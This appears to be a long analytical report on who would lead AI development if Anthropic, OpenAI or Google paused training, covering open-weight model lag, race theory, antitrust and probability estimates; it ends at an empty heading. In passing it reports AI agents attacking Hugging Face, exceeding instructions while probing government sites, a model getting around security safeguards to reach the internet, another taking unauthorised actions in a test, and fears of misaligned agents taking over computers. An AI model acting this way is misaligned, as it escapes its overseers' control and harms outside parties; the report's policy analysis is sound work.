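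Almost all of a company's employees can threaten to leave for a rival at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him within days. Those employees were defending a popular chief executive, so a pause that staff supported might not provoke a similar threat. The risk to a developer would be greater if its staff opposed a long pause that reduced the value of their shares.

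Some staff already want a slower pace. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI, and that neither company was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no laboratory had made enough progress on safety to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. All three statements appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Staff who share these views would have less reason to leave a company that paused. Those who disagreed with the pause would be the most likely to leave, so a rival might gain staff who care less about caution than the average Anthropic researcher.

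The extra labour from new recruits would probably make little difference at first. If they raised a rival's research labour by 10%, the formula gives a 5% faster pace, which would save about three days on a two-month gap. Their knowledge could save more time, because one person can explain a method that took a team months to discover. Trade secret law forbids taking confidential information, but it is hard to enforce against what someone remembers. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind has more protection in Britain, where it barred some staff from working for rivals for up to a year after they left, Business Insider reported in 2025.

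## Whether open-weight models could take the lead

An open-weight model at the frontier would differ from one held by OpenAI or Google because nobody could withdraw it. Once a developer publishes the weights, copies stay in circulation and users can remove the safeguards. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

Open-weight models are already taking over work that doesn't need the most capable model. Whether one could become the most capable depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from copying better closed models.

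### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model to match its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

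Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 52 days when it began offering the model through its own services on 23 October. Neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 changed after that. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so launch-day figures make open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

Epoch AI found a longer lag on its Capabilities Index, an average of four months from January to May 2026. Its test was lenient, because it counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

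The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it in July, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 was good at, then made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index includes research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

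Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months where they were private. Epoch AI says such tuning may make its own estimate too low. In hacking, where capability matters most for misuse, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October. AISI estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

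Developers' published scores for their own models are even less reliable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives Kimi 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.4%. Alibaba's charts for the same test give Kimi 67.2% and Opus 59.6%.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the best models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, and Mozilla put the doubling time of closed models' horizons at 5.5 months. With METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling, the same ratio gives a lag of 2.9 months (3.6 × log₂ 1.74).

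### Whether the gap is closing

Open-weight models might overtake closed ones without any pause if they were improving faster. Mozilla found that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models' time horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's newer figure suggests, the gap is slowly growing.

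A straight-line forecast of when open-weight models would catch up has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026) extended a trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *Prediction* and projected that the gap between open-weight and closed models would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of three months on that day.

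### Chips and money

Chinese customers owned about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about five times as much. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which these figures don't count, but they have much less money to do so. Six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

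Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computing power. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with few chips could keep up: inventing better methods than rivals with more chips, copying their methods, or using their models to train its own. Only the first could take it past the frontier, and Epoch AI doubts that developers with fewer chips invent faster, because testing new ideas takes computing power. Copying helps, but rivals can copy too, especially from models whose weights are public. A follower that learned a new method on the day a closed model came out would still need perhaps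 three months to train a model with it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025.

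A distilled model usually performs somewhat worse than the model whose outputs it was trained on. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. On harder competition problems, it scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a developer match a wide range of frontier abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

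A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that extraction is only part of the explanation. Moonshot made it by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a developer to have its own chips and practice tasks. Moonshot could also have used outputs from American models, so its account of the training doesn't show how much it depends on them.

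### What a pause by the leader would change for them

If Anthropic stopped training but kept selling access to Claude, Chinese developers could go on learning from Fable 5.2 until they came close to its level. By then OpenAI would probably have a better model for them to learn from. At its recent pace, OpenAI would need four to six weeks to match Fable 5.2, so the pause would delay that better model by about that long.

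The same four to six weeks limit how much open-weight models could gain on the frontier. If Moonshot kept up its normal pace while the frontier did not advance, its lag would fall from 93 days to between 51 and 65 days. After that, it would be following OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

Holding back a release could slow the followers more than halting training would, because they can't distil a model they can't use. Anthropic's late-November hold on new releases has this effect if its unreleased models are much better than what OpenAI and Google sell. The actual gap between open-weight models and the frontier would then grow.

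### Work that doesn't need the best model

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models for everyday work, and a House report describes three cases. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimates that replacing one of them would take six months. The third case is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026).

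The committees found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination. Amazon published Ergo eleven days after the report. The model may give some of these companies an American option, though it was about three months behind Kimi.

Mozilla found that open-weight and closed models can both already do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, without any pause by the leader. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, open-weight models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A leader that stopped releasing models would no longer make new tasks possible, and it would lose routine work to open-weight models and demanding work to OpenAI or Google.

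Some attacks don't need the best model either. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Moonshot tried to limit this kind of misuse by removing hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which is still far above its predecessor's 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

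### Why the best Chinese model may not be open

Wide use of an open-weight model may not bring its developer money to buy chips. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. If the leading developer paused and its customers switched to downloaded models, it would lose revenue, but Moonshot and Alibaba might gain very little.

That may help explain a recent change at Alibaba. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its top-tier Max models to be open, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it withheld the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max, and sold access instead. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that Alibaba promised open versions only of smaller models in the series.

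Qwen4-Max is not at the frontier. Alibaba reported that it scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, but Stan (2026) points out in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba's results were mixed. The model came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published. If Alibaba already prefers to sell access to a model that is behind rather than release its weights, a developer about to take the lead would have even more reason to do the same. Meta also argued for open models in 2024 but kept later ones closed. A Chinese developer could therefore take the lead with a closed model.

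### How long every closed developer would have to stop

For an open-weight model to become the most capable in the world, its developer would have to pass the unreleased models of closed developers as well as the public ones. If every closed developer stopped training and kept its existing models on sale, a rough estimate of the time needed is:

months needed = L + (u ÷ s)

L is the number of months by which open-weight models lag the best public model. Open-weight developers have roughly kept pace with the frontier, so the formula assumes they would take L months to match that model, while still learning from closed models. The unreleased models are a further u months ahead. Outsiders can't distil those, so progress from there would slow to a fraction s of the normal pace.

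Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research progress, a developer with as much research labour as the leaders but a tenth of their research compute would move at about 0.35 times their pace (s = 0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35). The table assumes that the best unreleased model is either no better than the best public one or two months ahead of it. For private benchmarks it uses nine months, the middle of the range.

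| Measure of the lag | Lag in months | Months needed if nothing is held back | Months needed if unreleased models are 2 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, 3 December | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Epoch AI's index, lenient test | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Epoch AI's index, strict test | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Private benchmarks | 9 | 9 | 15 |

The last column is more realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both produced major mathematical results with models that the public can't use. The two-month figure is an assumption, however, and each extra month of unreleased progress adds nearly three months to the total. Greenblatt's other plausible exponents would raise s to 0.5 and shorten the times in that column by a little under two months. Closed developers could also unintentionally shorten these times by releasing their held-back models at the start of the halt, because followers could learn from those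 models too. On the Progress Index, the time needed would then fall from nine months to about five.

For an open-weight model to take the lead, every closed developer would have to pause, including xAI, Meta and Alibaba. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused, xAI and Meta would be better placed than Moonshot to take the lead. Their public models were more than two months behind the leader in October, about as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but both companies have far more chips than Moonshot.

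A long enough halt would also end the defenders' head start, which AISI counts as a benefit of open-weight models' lag behind closed ones. Once an open-weight model passed the closed ones, attackers and defenders would get each new ability on the same day.

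## How rivals would react to a pause

Forecasts of who would succeed a paused leader usually assume that rivals carry on as before. A rival could instead speed up to take advantage of the pause, or slow down because the leader has. Suppose the leader stops training for three months and its nearest rival is one month of progress behind, roughly the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026.

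| Rival's response | Pace, compared with normal | Time to catch the leader | Position after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 1.25 | 24 days | 2.75 months ahead |
| Carries on | 1 | 1 month | 2 months ahead |
| Slows down | 0.5 | 2 months | Half a month ahead |
| Stops too | 0 | Never catches up | 1 month behind |

If the rival speeds up, it takes the lead only six days sooner, because it has so little ground to make up. Slowing to half pace delays it by a month. A rival would also struggle to speed up during a short pause, because it would depend mostly on chips it already had. The chance that the rival slows down therefore affects the date it takes the lead more than the chance that it speeds up. But a rival can also gain time by cutting its safety work, which could make it a more dangerous leader even if it took the lead only a few days sooner.

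### Economic models of races

Economists have studied similar choices in patent races, where several firms pay for research and the first to finish wins a patent. They disagree about how the others respond when one firm drops out. In a 1979 model by Glenn Loury, each firm commits its whole research budget at the start and spends more when it has fewer competitors. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in 1980, letting firms pay as they go, and found that each firm then spends less when it has fewer competitors. AI developers do some of both, since they sign contracts for chips years ahead but can change their experiments and staffing from month to month.

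In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers model a race in which firms try hardest when they are close together, and the leader tries harder than the follower. If AI developers behaved this way, a pause would intensify the race as the second-placed developer drew level. The race after that would depend on how close the third developer was.

These models are about spending. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds safety. Each team in its model has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner's precautions are s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely,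 where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can win by cutting its own to just below s − Δ, for an expected score of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. These are equal when:

s = Δ ÷ e

This is the most caution the leader can take, up to the maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the follower to cut corners and overtake it. Teams further back make no difference in this version of the model.

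For a rough illustration, assume that full precautions would cost a developer four months of progress, so that a one-month lead is worth 0.25.

| Lead over the next developer | Precautions if e = 0.5 | Precautions if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 25% of full | 12.5% of full |
| 1 month | 50% | 25% |
| 2 months | 100% | 50% |

Once the leader stops for good, the second developer moves into first place, and its lead is only its gap over the third. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, Anthropic was about four to six weeks ahead of OpenAI, but OpenAI was only one point ahead of Google, or 9 to 14 days at the recent pace of progress. In this model, OpenAI in first place would have room for at most about half as much caution as Anthropic has now, even if the two companies cared equally about safety. If Google were out of the race too, OpenAI's nearest active rivals would be more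 than two months behind, and OpenAI would have room for full precautions at the lower level of enmity.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed a race that ends when one developer wins. First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands at least five times in 2026, and the companies that lost it kept their customers and later released better models. A developer that can recover within weeks has less reason to cut corners. The assumption would become more realistic if AI could improve itself so quickly that a small lead became permanent, which is one reason developers worry about automated AI research.

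If Anthropic paused and OpenAI overtook it, Anthropic would at first be just behind and could resume training whenever it liked, so OpenAI's lead would be close to zero however far back Google was. Google's position would determine the size of OpenAI's lead only if the pause were long or Anthropic could not easily reverse it.

Some precautions slow a developer too little to decide a race. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models during research adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. Even if this applied to all of a developer's research compute, Ryan Greenblatt's formula implies that research would go only about 8% slower. A rival one month behind that skipped the monitoring would need about a year to catch up through that advantage alone. Delaying a training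 run by six weeks sets a developer back far more, so competition should put more pressure on decisions of that kind.

Developers also know less about each other than this version of the model assumes, because the best AI systems are often secret. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger rises when teams know more about everyone's capabilities. That is a problem for verifying a pause, since outside inspectors and shared capability tests would give rivals that knowledge. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and the main reason to want the information is to check an agreement to slow down.

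Finally, the teams know the risk from the start, whereas real companies learn about it as they go. In the summer of 2026, two close competitors both stopped some of their training after their own models alarmed them.

### The training halts of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI was the first to pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it described the pause on 18 August. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

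Anthropic at first seemed to be carrying on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Around the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traced the halt to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

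The two halts probably overlapped, but each company had its own incident to deal with, and neither is known to have stopped because the other did. Anyone judging Anthropic's reaction in mid-August would also have been wrong, because a company can pause for weeks without telling anyone.

OpenAI paused training again in late September. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Lotz instead attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

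| Developer | What stopped | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents with its own models |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training of its latest models | Up to four weeks between the announcements | Agents exceeding their instructions; a model reaching the internet |
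| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | No specific incident |

OpenAI's autumn halt is the closest thing to a test of what happens when one developer near the frontier stops while the others continue. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index on 30 September, just after the halt began. Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, five days after OpenAI said it had resumed. OpenAI was back in second place by 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

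Google was almost certainly well into developing both Gemini models before OpenAI paused, so their release doesn't show that Google sped up in response. The pause seems to have done little lasting harm to OpenAI's position, although nobody outside the company knows how good GPT-6.2 Astra would have been without it. No careless developer from outside the top three took the lead during those weeks, which fits the view that short pauses mostly change the order of the top three.

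### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic announced its next delay on 30 November, with no incident to respond to. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining from November to January to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

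Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are so close together (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Time horizons double every 3.6 months, so six weeks of progress multiplies them by about 1.3 (2^(1.4 ÷ 3.6)). A developer whose best model could do 27-hour tasks would normally reach about 35 hours in that time. The delay should set Anthropic back less than this, because it applies only to pretraining and the company can still improve its existing models.

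Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, which probably loses it even less research time. Based on METR's small experiment and Greenblatt's formula, a model four months newer makes research about 1.38 times as fast. Anthropic would therefore lose about four days of research by using the older model for two weeks each time it trained a model that much better. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first. On the same assumptions, each developer would lose two and a half to three and a half weeks of research per model. According to a Chinese-language article by InfoQ (2026), he considers even 14 days enough to prevent the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

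OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Lotz, they also proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Both proposals were for the whole industry, and OpenAI did not pair them with a matching delay to its own training. The essay also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

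Other moves look like replies but came too early. On 18 November, OpenAI published a safety framework covering the whole life of a model. Four days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the whole industry gauge capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI on one point. In a footnote to the November essay, it credited OpenAI with having assessed the risks of internal training and use since the summer.

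A week is too short to tell how rivals will react. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and may not release the resulting model until months after a run begins. If Google had decided on 1 December to move chips from its other products to DeepMind, outsiders would probably see no effect before the spring. The same would be true if OpenAI had quietly postponed a run.

### How quickly a rival matched Claude Mythos

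Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview provides a longer record of how rivals react. The relevant facts are when another developer had a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities and what that developer did with it.

The first clear sign that a rival had matched Anthropic's Mythos came on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. That was four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos and about five months after Anthropic's researchers began using it. Five months is best read as a rough upper limit on the gap, because OpenAI may have matched Mythos earlier without saying so, and its "Critical" threshold isn't a direct comparison with Mythos.

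Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra for much the same reason that Anthropic had held back Mythos. GPT-6 Astra was on the Artificial Analysis index by 9 September, so the delay lasted about a month at most.

By then Anthropic had itself replaced Mythos with Claude Fable 5, released in June, which The Decoder described as the first public model in the Mythos class. Customers could not use it for part of that month. An Anthropic product leader told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. Anthropic therefore seems to have been the first developer to offer the public something close to the model it had withheld, about two months later and with more safeguards.

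Less restricted, open-weight models probably reached Mythos's April level in hacking in October or November, if they trailed by six to seven months as Epoch AI estimated. Developers and governments had about half a year to fix software before then, and Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos did not obviously shorten that period.

This is evidence against the idea that a careless rival immediately takes the place of any developer that pauses, but it applies only to pausing releases. Anthropic kept training models and using Mythos in its own research, so rivals never had a chance to overtake it at the frontier. OpenAI may have been more cautious with Astra because of Anthropic's example, or because of the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

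### Why a pause might spread

Several developers have said they would slow down if others did. Anthropic made this offer in June, provided outsiders could check, and Appendix A of its policy contains a narrower promise to match competitors' safety measures. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta later signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours.

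Amodei then set out a plan in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

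The plan has three steps. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, they keep their promises whether both slow down or both keep racing. For the promises to cause a slowdown, one company has to slow down first in a way the other can see. If Anthropic went first, an evaluator inside the company could confirm that pretraining had stopped, which OpenAI could not verify from a blog post.

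Two days after the September essay appeared, Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. These three developers have the best models, so a slowdown they all joined would delay the frontier by much more than one company could. Lehane did not name Musk's company, xAI. It was more than two months behind in October, so its participation would matter more the longer the slowdown lasted.

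The companies' behaviour partly supports their words. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked every laboratory to stop training its most powerful models for six months, and none did. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training twice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Most of the halts so far have followed accidents at the company that halted. A company pausing because another had done so would be much stronger evidence that pauses spread.

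### Customers, investors and China

A company that slows down for safety risks losing customers to a better model, but its share price may not fall. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is hard to interpret. Nolan notes that unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and some investors may have bought for that reason. Six weeks is also too short to cause a large loss of revenue. Still, the rise makes it harder for other companies to argue that shareholders would never tolerate a short pause.

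Competition from China is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one. If American companies are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models at most, as Amodei believes, a six-week joint pause would preserve most of that lead, but a year-long one could erase it. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

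President Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lead. In September he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. His position makes a rule binding all companies less likely, though they could still slow down voluntarily.

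### Antitrust limits on an agreed pause

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development the same way.

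A court might reject safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

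The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then stop developing similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

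Four consumers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, within days of Altman's reply. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs treat as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They treat Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. These are only allegations, but they give companies a reason to say less about how they would respond to a rival's pause.

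If developers slowed down without saying so, they would reduce their legal risk but do little to reassure one another. A leader whose rivals had all quietly slowed down might still believe that pausing would give one of them the lead. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposals include a similar rule, blocking the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Under such a law, a developer at the threshold would have to stop whether or not it trusted its rivals to do the same.

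## One successor or several, by who pauses and for how long

The evidence doesn't point to a single successor, but it narrows the field enough for rough probabilities. The percentages below are an original estimate, not a published forecast. They come from five steps:

1. Rank the rivals by present capability. On public scores, OpenAI is four to six weeks behind Anthropic, Google is 9 to 14 days behind OpenAI, and xAI and Meta are at least two months behind Anthropic.
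2. Allow for unreleased models. A company's best internal model is assumed to be up to four months ahead of its best public one.
3. Adjust for growth in computing power and research labour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.
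4. Add the resources that the paused developer gives up, such as the 0.9 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was due to be renting from SpaceX by December.
5. Allow for rivals' reactions, from slowing to half their normal pace to speeding up by a quarter.

The first two steps give a starting figure by simple arithmetic. The other three need judgement, which is why the final results are ranges.

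### A six-week pause, worked through

Suppose Anthropic stops all training for six weeks while its rivals keep their normal pace. At the middle of each range, OpenAI starts five weeks behind and Google about six and a half. When the pause ends, OpenAI's public models are a week ahead of Anthropic's, and Google's are about five days behind.

Differences between unreleased models could easily outweigh such small gaps. If each company's internal model is between zero and four months ahead of its public one, with every value equally likely, then after six weeks OpenAI has a 41% chance of leading, Anthropic has a 32% chance of still leading, and Google has a 27% chance. If both rivals slowed to half their pace in response, Anthropic's chance would rise to 49%.

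An OpenAI chart of how well its models predict text gives some evidence of what the company has in reserve. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, read approximate values off the chart, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.78, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.76 and an unreleased model 0.73. The two public models came out ten and a half weeks apart, so at that pace the unreleased one is about three and a half months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, OpenAI's chance of leading after six weeks would be more than 95%, and it might be in front already. But an error of 0.005 in each reading would change that gap by months, and Anthropic and Google have not published comparable figures. The estimate therefore shifts only partly towards OpenAI.

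### The estimates

The table gives each developer's chance of having the most capable model, released or not, on the day the pause ends. Only the developer named in the first column stops training, and it keeps using and selling its existing models. "Others" means mainly xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers.

| Who pauses | Six weeks | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI 35–60%, Anthropic 20–40%, Google 15–30%, others 0–3% | OpenAI 40–60%, Google 30–50%, others 5–10%, Anthropic 0–5% | Google 35–50%, OpenAI 25–45%, others 15–30% |
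| OpenAI | Anthropic 65–80%, Google 10–25%, OpenAI 5–15%, others 0–3% | Anthropic 60–80%, Google 15–35%, others 3–8% | Anthropic 40–55%, Google 30–45%, others 10–20% |
| Google | Anthropic 55–75%, OpenAI 20–40%, Google 0–5%, others 0–3% | Anthropic 50–70%, OpenAI 25–45%, others 3–8% | Anthropic 40–60%, OpenAI 25–45%, others 10–20% |

The OpenAI and Google rows ignore Anthropic's current delay to pretraining, which would lower its chances a little.

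### If Anthropic pauses

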